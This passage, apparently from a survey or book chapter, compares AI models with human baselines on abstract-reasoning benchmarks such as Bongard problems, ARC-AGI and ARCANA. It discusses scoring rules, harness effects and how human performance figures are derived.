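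The models' written reasoning showed three common errors. Some models reported features that weren't in the picture or patterns that weren't in the text. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, treated string lengths of 6, 10 and 13 as a roughly steady increase when the rule was about types of character. Some used an elaborate idea like a "symmetry grid" instead of a simple rule, such as combining two cells. A model could also find roughly the right rule but write a string that didn't fit the cell. GPT-5 inferred that one cell needed six vowels and wrote a string with six, but the cell needed five lower-case vowels and only four of the six were lower-case.

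Listing the common kinds of rule in the prompt made no significant difference in any format. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in abstract reasoning itself. In the image format, as with KiVA, the models may instead have misread the images.

Most of these models have since been superseded, and evidence on newer ones is thin. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a "fluid intelligence" score of 29.3% for GPT-5.2 and 82.7% for people. This category draws on existing abstract reasoning tests, so the results are not Raven's scores, but the gap is similar. An 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on the same categories of puzzle scored 63.8%. As with the small network that nearly solved KiVA, training on the kind of problem being tested can matter more than general ability.

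### Bongard problems

Someone solving a RAVEN matrix can learn in advance which attributes matter, but someone solving a Bongard problem can't. Each of these problems, which Mikhail Bongard published in his 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*, has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find a rule that separates the two sides. In one problem, the shapes on one side have smooth borders. In another, each shape narrows to a "neck", which is horizontal on one side and vertical on the other. Few solvers will have thought about neck direction before, so they have to work out which attribute matters as well as how it differs.

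Solvers of Bongard problems usually state the rule in a sentence, because other kinds of answer reveal less. If the solver only had to put a new drawing on the correct side, guessing would succeed half the time, and a solver could also get it right by following something other than the rule. With a list of possible rules, the solver would know what to look for. But open answers such as sentences are harder to grade, and more than one rule may separate the drawings. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, had two people judge each answer and counted it as correct only if both agreed.

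### Combining programs with language

Langenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two tasks. In the first, which they call verification, the model received the correct rule and five drawings from each side, and had to sort the remaining two. They repeated this until the model had sorted all twelve drawings. In the second, the model saw all twelve and had to state the rule.

They also built a system around each model. After seeing the solutions to a few other problems, the model proposes 12 rules and writes short programs that try to sort the drawings by each rule. For a rule like "elongated or compact", a program can measure how close a shape is to a circle, but the model can't easily guess the right cutoff. It therefore suggests a range, and an optimisation procedure searches for the value that sorts the example drawings best. If no program gets at least 90% of the examples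 right, the model sorts the drawings by reasoning in words instead.

| Solver | Drawings sorted correctly, rule given (%) | Rules found (out of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 24 |
| GPT-4o with the system | 79.0 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the system | 86.5 | 51 |
| Average person | – | 47 |

One column counts drawings and the other counts whole problems, and guessing gets about half the drawings right. After the correction for guessing, Claude could sort about 67% of the drawings but found only 44% of the rules. GPT-4o's figures are 55% and 24%. Finding the rule was therefore harder than sorting for both models, though sorting was far from perfect even when they were given the rule.

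On spatial problems, Claude sorted 79% of the drawings correctly with programs alone and 74% with words alone. Words did better on problems about number, 88% to 76%, apparently because the parts to count differ from drawing to drawing, which makes it hard to write one program for all of them. Langenfeld and colleagues see another advantage in programs. A program does exactly what its code specifies, whereas a model whose stated rule is to separate spirals from other shapes may actually be using some other cue.

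The human scores come from a 2025 study by Wüst and colleagues, in which the five best people solved about 63 problems on average. Claude solved 51 with the system, more than the average person but well below the best. The system also had the solutions to other problems as examples, so the comparison with people is less direct.

Langenfeld and colleagues found that people and the system both did well when the idea was simple, and both failed on odd combinations, such as small circles placed on different arcs. The system did worse than people on a problem where a triangle lies on top of a circle, which requires seeing depth in a flat drawing. It also failed when the rule was whether a triangle is on the concave side of an arc. The models had matched people on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes, but the system never proposed combining the two ideas. Having it check more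 of the rules it proposes would not help if the right one is not among them.

These problems are decades old, so the models may have seen the answers in training. To test this, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides in the sorting task, and the scores barely changed (77.1% for GPT-4o and 83.8% for Claude). They conclude that memory doesn't fully explain the results. However, the model is given the rule in that task, so remembering the solution would hardly help. The swap is therefore little evidence of whether the models remembered any of the rules they found.

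### Bongard problems with realistic pictures

Using new pictures for Bongard problems reduces the risk that models answer from memory, although the rules stay the same. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) contains 5,400 problems that use realistic images to express Bongard's original rules, such as arrows pointing in the same direction versus different directions. An image generator made the pictures, and two people checked that each one showed the intended rule and nothing from the problem's other side, rejecting 30% of them.

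Pawlonka and colleagues used several tasks. In one, the model picks the rule from a list of up to 16. In another, it sorts a new picture without being told the rule. In a third, it does the same sorting from written descriptions of the pictures. The table gives the percentage correct for the best open model overall and for the best of three commercial models. The other two commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

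| Task | Chance | InternVL2.5 78B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the rule from 16 | 6 | 57 | 82 |
| Sort a new picture | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Sort from descriptions | 50 | 57 | 70 |

Both models were much better at recognising the rule in a list than at finding and using it themselves. Gemini scored 82% on choosing the rule and 65% on sorting the picture. Corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing the rule in 81% of problems and knowing how to sort the picture in only 30%. The list makes the task easier because the wrong rules come from other problems, and a model can rule out many of them from a general impression of the pictures. With only two rules to choose from, InternVL2.5 scored 91%.

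None of the four open models did better than chance at sorting a new picture. A simple program that did not infer a rule scored 52%. It compared the new picture with those on each side and chose the side whose least similar picture was the closer match. Written descriptions helped most models a little, which suggests that part of their difficulty is comparing many images at once.

InternVL2.5 did well on rules about size, shape and branching, but poorly on rules about outlines, rotation and angles. When choosing from four rules, it recognised "outline figures or solid figures" only 22% of the time, slightly below chance. In their explanations, it and the other models often gave a rule that fitted only some of the pictures on a side, or one that fitted both sides. Some explanations mixed up the sides, and others relied on superficial features.

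Pawlonka and colleagues also asked the four open models to write the rule in their own words, which is the task closest to Bongard's original. All the models scored very low on standard measures of how similar their answers were to the recorded rule in wording and meaning. These measures can penalise a correct rule that is worded differently, but a manual check of some answers also found that the models generally struggled. There is no count of correct rules to compare with the 44 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found in the original drawings.

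Some of the errors may come from pictures that are too similar to each other. If the rule is "vertical" and most of the examples are trees, "nature" fits them almost as well. When Pawlonka and colleagues divided the problems into three groups by how varied the pictures were, InternVL2.5 picked the right rule from 16 options for 50% of the problems in the least varied group and 62% in the most varied.

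## ARC grid puzzles and the scores reached by 2026

ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) grid puzzles are easier to grade than Bongard problems, whose answers are sentences stating a rule. In an ARC puzzle, the solver uses the rule to produce a new grid, which a computer can compare with the correct one. The original puzzles, from 2019, are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format with harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of example grids with small games.

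### One puzzle in two forms

ARC grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and a puzzle usually has two to five example pairs. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind:

| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ⬛🟥⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛🟩 |
| Row 2 | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 🟦⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ |
| Row 3 | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛🟥⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 🟦⬛⬛ | 🟨⬛⬛ |

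The first example fits at least three rules: the red cell could be moving down two rows or falling to the bottom, or the whole grid could be flipping upside down. The blue cell moves down only one row, which rules out a two-row move, and a flip would have left it in the middle row. The remaining rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the new grid, the yellow cell is already at the bottom and the green one falls to the bottom-right corner, so the answer has two black rows and then yellow, black, green.

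A model that takes only text gets the same grids as digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 4 0 0 |

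A person looking at the picture sees the red cell drop. A model that reads the grid as digits, row by row, gets a sequence of nine in which the 2, representing the red cell, moves from second place to eighth. The model has to use the width of the grid to work out that the cell fell two rows.

### What the puzzles are meant to measure

The AI researcher François Chollet created the puzzles and explained the idea behind them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system can get it from a lot of practice or from knowledge its developers built in. For him, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is:

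intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The last three terms are measured against the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting knowledge supplies. Experience is the share that its training data supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing given both the starting system and the best solution to the training examples. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. If priors and experience add up to 0.9 for one and 0.45 for the other, their scores are 0.33 and 0.67. The small network that nearly solved KiVA after training on a stream of generated problems would have a lot of skill but also a lot of experience, and so a low score.

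No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so the formula can guide the design of tests but not their grading. ARC tries to keep the formula's denominator small. Every puzzle is different, which limits practice, and each has only a few examples. The puzzles should need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people may have from birth or learn very early. It includes objects, small numbers, and basic geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. Chollet recommends comparing people and machines only when they start with similar knowledge, so the puzzles involve no language or facts about the world.

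But an ARC score measures only skill, without adjusting for priors and experience, so a model that has trained on thousands of similar grids can get the same score as one that has never seen any. The limits on practice have also worked imperfectly. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 21% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the 2020 entries together solved 49%, mostly with this kind of brute-force search. Four contests used the same 100 hidden puzzles and returned about 10,000 scores to participants, which may have leaked information about the puzzles.

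*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes the ARC format because each puzzle has a single correct answer and contains everything needed to find it, so a system can solve it without exploring. This limits what ARC can show about intelligence in general, but it matters less for analogy, since an ordinary analogy problem also contains all its terms.

### ConceptARC and GPT-4V in 2023

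Solving one puzzle about counting doesn't show that a system understands counting. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) tests understanding more systematically, with ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three new grids to solve, for a total of 480. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only objects of the same shape, and in another, only lines with the same orientation. In a third, a line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left one if they aren't. The puzzles are deliberately easier than the original ARC puzzles, many of which are hard even for people.

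People solved 91% of the grids and GPT-4 at most 25%. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, then addressed two ways the comparison may have been unfair to GPT-4. They gave it fuller instructions and a solved example. They also tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, because people had seen pictures while GPT-4 had received digits. To save money, they tested GPT-4V only on 48 extra puzzles, the simplest the designers could make. The table gives the percentage solved, using each model's best results.

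| Solver | 480 regular grids | 48 simplest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People, from pictures | 91 | 95 |
| Winner of the 2020 contest, from digits | 52 | 81 |
| GPT-4, from digits | 33 | 69 |
| GPT-4V, from images | – | 25 |

People, GPT-4 and the contest program each had three attempts per grid (pass@3). The 91% figure leaves out 67 of the 482 participants because they failed the simplest puzzles or gave empty or nonsensical explanations, while the 95% figure includes everyone.

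GPT-4's scores varied widely by concept. It solved about 60% of the puzzles about top and bottom in two dimensions and about 30% of those about top and bottom in three dimensions. On puzzles that require extracting an object from the grid, it scored 13%, while people scored 86%. One possible reason is that an object in a list of digits is a scattered set of equal numbers, which the model must first group together.

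In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), GPT-4V described the right output for 2 of 50 original ARC puzzles and had the right logic but the wrong output for 3 more. The researchers let it describe its answers in words because it could not reliably copy a grid from an image into text. Its score is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning, since it could have been bad at finding rules or could have been looking for rules in grids it had misread. Its successes were also unstable. It solved 12 puzzles without a worked example and 11 with one, but only seven were the same.

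Mitchell and colleagues graded only the output grid, so a correct grid counted as a success even if GPT-4V had described the wrong rule. Researchers have since used ConceptARC to examine such mismatches. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that neither the text-only GPT-4 nor GPT-4V could form abstractions at a human level. That was a fair description of the text-only model in 2023, but both models are long out of date.

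### From o3 to the ARC Prize of 2026

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until late 2024. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and an annual contest. In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The foundation's revised cost estimates are about $27 a puzzle for the first run and $4,560 for the second, while Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000.

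Chollet speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, each of which works like a program written in words. He thought earlier models could only retrieve programs they had already learned. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it was unclear how much of the gain came from practice with the format. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

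The same released model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. This was the highest score among the systems that Chollet and colleagues listed in May 2025, but they consider scores below 5% to be mostly noise. The new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole with the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before, or the context changes how a rule applies. Chollet and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a puzzle could be included even if most people failed it.

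Models have since nearly solved both sets. The table gives the o3 scores from Chollet and colleagues and 2026 scores from ARC Prize, in per cent.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 2026 | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5 | 94.2 |
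| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

Ten entries in ARC Prize's list have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer separates the best models.

The contest is harder in one respect, because entries must run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In the results released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) both put the best score, by Yi-Chia Chen, at 91.25%. Faisal also reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is more than ten times o3's score, so some success on ARC-AGI-2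 doesn't require a large language model.

### Solving a grid by writing a program

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries of 2026, a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to fit on four graphics cards. Several copies of the model work as agents in separate workspaces, where each writes and tests programs that transform grids. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

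On the puzzle with the falling cells, an agent might first write a program that flips the grid upside down. This program reproduces example 1 but leaves the blue cell of example 2 in the middle row, so the agent can identify the error. It could then write one that moves each coloured cell to the bottom of its column. This second program reproduces both examples, so the agent runs it on the new grid. ARC Prize (2025) calls methods that repeatedly revise an answer "refinement loops" and describes them as the main development of 2025.

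The 2020 winners also searched for programs that fit the examples, but they could only combine prewritten operations. A language model can write new operations, and it can choose likely rules instead of trying every combination. Running a program on the examples also checks a rule more reliably than reasoning in words does. Chollet made this point about o3, whose "programs" are sentences that can't be run, so another model has to judge whether they fit.

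The check isn't complete, because several programs can fit all the examples. One program might move every coloured cell to the bottom row, while another drops each cell until it lands on something. Both reproduce the two examples and give the correct answer for the new grid. They would differ only if two cells shared a column, in which case the first program would put both in the same place and lose one, and the second would stack them. As in the cup problem, a correct answer doesn't show which rule the system used, but here one can find out by reading the program.

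Frieder attributes his score to many design and training choices combined, so the result doesn't show how much program writing contributes by itself.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 games without instructions. The solver has to work out what the moves do and what the goal is by playing. This is further from an analogy problem than the earlier ARC puzzles, because the solver isn't given example pairs and has to make its own by comparing the screen before and after each move. The score depends on how many actions the solver takes relative to a human baseline, and 100% means matching that baseline on every level.

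ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard one lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The two runs used different reasoning settings, but that doesn't explain the gap, since Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at the setting used for the 62.7% run. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

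Other models show the same gap. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and a condensed history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

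The higher scores are better evidence of what these models can do, because the adapter gives them a memory but no information about the games. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, which is useful for comparisons, but it puts models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and costs are reported.

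Writing programs also works on the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This raises the total somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a rise from 13%.

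### Solving grids without seeing them

The 2026 scores show that AI systems can find a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid, even in puzzles their developers have not seen. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that language models could do this at all. Copying the examples would not produce the right grid, so matching surface features is not enough to solve a puzzle. But most of the analogies are near ones, in which the examples and the new problem are of a similar kind.

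The scores are much weaker evidence of how well models reason about pictures, because most entries receive the grids as digits. The games also reach the models as text, as a 64 by 64 grid of colour numbers. A high ARC score is therefore compatible with the poor scores on images of Raven's matrices, where the models had to identify the shapes themselves. People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, so a model that matches their score has done a somewhat different task. The digits don't necessarily give models an unfair advantage, since most people would find them harder to work with.

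A model that reads the grid as digits still has to find the objects in it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a system that organises the numbers into objects before the model acts. The system scored 16.53 on the contest's games, 13.7 times as much as an earlier prize-winning system with the same model and graphics card. This is good evidence that grouping the digits matters, but the subtitle's claim is too strong, because Frieder's entry used a compressed version of the same model on the same type of card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, with agents that tested guesses about the rules and kept notes on them.

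Solving a puzzle also doesn't show that the solver could use the rule again. ARC-AGI-1 usually requires only one new grid per puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver can apply the same rule across closely related cases. In the puzzle with the falling cells, one such case would have the green cell directly above the yellow one. The program that stacks cells and the program that sends them all to the bottom row would then give different answers.

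## What counts as human performance

GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and whether that is above human level depends on which human score it is compared with. ARC Prize (2025) published two when it launched the test: 100% for a "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the average person. The best models are still slightly below the first score and far above the second.

The human score had to be 100% because Chollet and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, at least in part. When they tried candidate puzzles on 407 people, 62% of attempts on the whole pool succeeded. On the puzzles they kept, the success rate was 66%, or 75% if every puzzle has equal weight.

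*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even these figures are too high because easy training puzzles dominate them. Nine or ten people tried each of the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score models, and an average of 4.8 solved it, which is at most 53%. The post also says that the 98% ARC Prize lists for ARC-AGI-1 in its "at least 2 humans" row is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The row therefore compares one person's score on ARC-AGI-1 with a pooled score on ARC-AGI-2.

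The post gave two possible explanations for the low average. Some puzzles might have two or three equally good answers, so that finding the intended one is partly luck, or the puzzles might just be hard. The post called the second explanation more likely but still predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 has now done so, which makes the first explanation look weak, because two guesses per puzzle would not be enough for such a score if many puzzles were ambiguous.

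ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as fully solvable by humans, which again means that at least two people beat each one. Of the 342 human plays it lists for the 25 public games, 145 (42%) ended in a win. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of 14 beat another. ARC Prize first took the baseline number of actions from the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player because one lucky choice by a fast player could set the standard for everyone.

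### The average person on ARC-AGI-1

ARC Prize's human average for ARC-AGI-1, 64.2%, comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of the public puzzles. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person got five random puzzles from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 harder evaluation puzzles, and about ten people tried each puzzle. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. The table gives the percentage solved.

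| Attempts allowed | Average person, training | Average person, evaluation | At least one person, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9 | 47.8 | 95.8 |
| Two | 72.6 | 60.2 | 97.8 |
| Three | 76.2 | 64.2 | 98.8 |

The same people on the same evaluation puzzles score 48% with one attempt and 64% with three, and the group as a whole scores nearly 100%. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. If attempts were independent and each had a chance p of success, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 47.8%, three attempts would give 86%. People reached only 64%, because someone who fails a puzzle once is more likely than average to fail it again.

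People also gain more from a second attempt than models do. ARC Prize allows a model two attempts, but these are independent runs, so the model doesn't find out that the first was wrong. In H-ARC, a second attempt raised people's evaluation score by about a quarter and the scores of two AI systems by 7% and 9%. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better at correcting themselves. But the system with the 9% gain, built on GPT-4o, picked its guesses by a vote among thousands of programs, so it had no feedback to learn from.

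The average also depends on how unanswered puzzles are counted. Of the 946 people who started the evaluation puzzles, 242 left early. Counting their missing answers as wrong lowers the average to 55.9%, and counting them as right raises it to 68.9%. Individual scores varied much more, with a third of the participants solving every evaluation puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none.

LeGris and colleagues treat the average score as a measure of how well a paid online worker does at a given rate of pay. They consider the pooled result, 790 of 800 puzzles solved by at least one participant, better evidence of what people can do in principle. That is reasonable, but the pooled result does not show whether any one person could solve all of the puzzles.

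### ARCANA and its four human scores

ARCANA puzzles take their rules from the world outside the grid. In one, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. Ice that touches hot water melts, and both become cold water, filling as many cells as they did together. In related puzzles, the ice melts only if sunlight reaches it. Someone who thinks of melting has most of the rule at once, without having to work it out from three to five examples of coloured cells.

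The hardest puzzles use distant analogies. One represents Kepler's second law, which says that the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The orbit is a blocky outline, and the purple area between two green lines stays the same size from input to output. Chen and colleagues admit that readers may find this far-fetched, and only one of the six people who tried the puzzle solved it. They also note that a solver could get it right by noticing that the purple area is constant, without thinking of planets. Recognizing distant analogies therefore helps in solving ARCANA puzzles but is not strictly necessary.

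Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, about eight per puzzle, with one attempt each. One of the researchers graded all the answers by hand and marked a wrong answer as a slip if the person had clearly found the rule but got one or two cells wrong. Slips made up 10.6% of the answers. The four human scores differ in whether slips count as correct, and in whether the score is an average over answers or a count of the puzzles that at least two people solved.

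GPT 5.2, the best of the four models, had 12 attempts per puzzle. Half gave it the grids as digits, and the other half added pictures and a suggestion to look for a real-world analogy. A puzzle counted as solved if any of the 12 attempts was right. Chen and colleagues also report how often a single attempt succeeded. The table shows the gap between GPT 5.2 and people under each rule. Slips are forgiven for GPT 5.2 whenever they are forgiven for people. Scores are percentages and gaps are in percentage points.

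| Rule for people | People | GPT 5.2, any of 12 attempts | Gap | GPT 5.2, single attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, exact match | 58.4 | 48.3 | 10 | 17.0 | 41 |
| Average answer, slips forgiven | 69.0 | 51.2 | 18 | 18.9 | 50 |
| At least two people right, exact match | 93.5 | 48.3 | 45 | 17.0 | 76 |
| At least two people right, slips forgiven | 96.0 | 51.2 | 45 | 18.9 | 77 |

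The same answers can give a gap between people and GPT 5.2 of 10 points or 77, depending on how they are compared. Chen and colleagues' main comparison sets the average person's one attempt against the model's best of 12, which gives the smallest kind of gap. Comparing one attempt with one attempt gives 41 points, or 50 if slips are forgiven. Comparing the pool of people with the pool of attempts gives 45, although this still favours the model, which had more attempts and needed only one success instead of two.

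Pooling a model's attempts also differs from pooling people's. If GPT 5.2 had a 17% chance on every puzzle, 12 independent attempts would solve 89% of them. Its 12 attempts solved 48%, so its successes must have clustered on the same puzzles. A second person may remember a law of physics that the first has forgotten, but a second run of the same model has the same knowledge as the first.

The scores of 93.5% and 96% would have been 100% if Chen and colleagues had dropped the puzzles that fewer than two people solved, as ARC-AGI-2 did. They kept those puzzles because failure on a far analogy can mean that the participants didn't know the source. ARCANA's pooled score is therefore more informative than ARC-AGI-2's, because it could have come out low.

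Forgiving slips also affects the comparison between models. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 29.2% to 43.1% but GPT 5.2's by only three points. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 18.7% of the puzzles exactly, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7.2%. Gemini may have found more rules than its exact score reflects, and it named a fitting analogy for 91.5% of the puzzles, against 79.5% for GPT 5.2. Among people, naming a fitting analogy correlated only moderately with drawing the right grid (0.39).

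The models had particular trouble with two categories. On the animal puzzles, people got 92%, while GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 33%. On puzzles about deeper properties of liquids, such as buoyancy, people got 63%, GPT 5.2 got 14% and Gemini got none. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini recognised the pulley every time and solved 67%, while GPT 5.2 never recognised it and solved none. Some models matched or beat the average person in categories that depend on moving patterns precisely. There are only 200 puzzles across 35 categories, so each of these percentages is based on a handful of puzzles.

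All four models are now out of date. GPT-5.2 scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-2 at its highest setting, far below its successor GPT-6.2, so the gap on ARCANA has probably shrunk as well.

### Unequal conditions

Even with the same scoring rule, people and models may not be doing the same task, because the format often differs. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which used ConceptARC, people saw images and got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt, while o3 got 77.1% when given the grids as digits and 5.6% when given images. The 91% human score from the earlier study was for three attempts.

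People may also know more about the test than the models do. The ARCANA participants went through a tutorial and had to solve a practice puzzle about gravity before they could start. The two people who provided the human score for *VisAnalog* had a list of the possible image transformations, while the models had only the images. The list probably helped, because it turned an open question into a choice between a few known edits.

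Many human scores come from very small samples. The 100% human score for *CARV* comes from three participants. The VisAnalog score comes from 40 questions, ten for each level of difficulty, so its 90% at a given level means nine correct answers. A solver with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% could plausibly get that result. This matters less when the models are far behind, as they were on both tests, but samples this small can't show whether a model at 85% has caught up.

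Time and pay affect how hard people try. The H-ARC participants earned $10 for five puzzles, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen one of the five and adequately described the solution. On ARC-AGI-2, people earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to the LessWrong post, this rewards skipping hard puzzles, because the time limit applies to the whole session and not to each puzzle. The ARCANA students had 120 hours and a bonus for each right answer, which gave them good reason to persist. This may partly explain why they averaged 58% on one attempt at puzzles with far-fetched sources, while the H-ARC workers averaged 48% on their first attempt at the ARC evaluation puzzles. The students were also a narrower group, and Chen and colleagues warn that the students' scores may not carry over to people who know less about the sources.

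People and models can also be compared by cost. On ARCANA, each puzzle cost $6.93 for people and $11.84 for GPT 5.2. ARC Prize reports $17 per puzzle for its human panel on ARC-AGI-2 but thinks $2 to $5 would be enough, because much of the cost went toward getting people to turn up.

### Comparing errors instead of scores

Two solvers can have the same score and fail in different ways. LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong grids with those of the GPT-4o system and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the grid had the right dimensions, all three got roughly 19% of the cells wrong. But people made different mistakes from the machines, since their wrong answers differed from the machines' in about 25% of the cells. On the evaluation puzzles, 9.2% of people's errors were exact copies of a grid in the problem, compared with 3.5% for the GPT-4o system and 1.6% for Claude. Most of these copies were of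 the new grid. The interface had a button for copying that grid, so some people may have been giving up.

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared the errors of models and children more systematically. They used answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six multiple-choice tasks: maths, vocabulary, sentence understanding, reasoning about other people's beliefs, mentally rotating shapes, and Raven-style matrix reasoning. Comparing models with children gives "human level" another meaning, because adults and children can differ widely on the same test, as they did on KiVA.

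The children didn't all see the same questions, because the software chose harder ones for those who were doing well. A raw percentage would therefore underrate the stronger children. Tan and colleagues instead estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the basic version of their model, the chance of a right answer is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child whose ability is one point higher has a 73% chance. Allowing for lucky guesses among four options raises these chances to 62.5% and 80%. From the ability and difficulty estimates, the researchers could estimate how every child would have done on every question.

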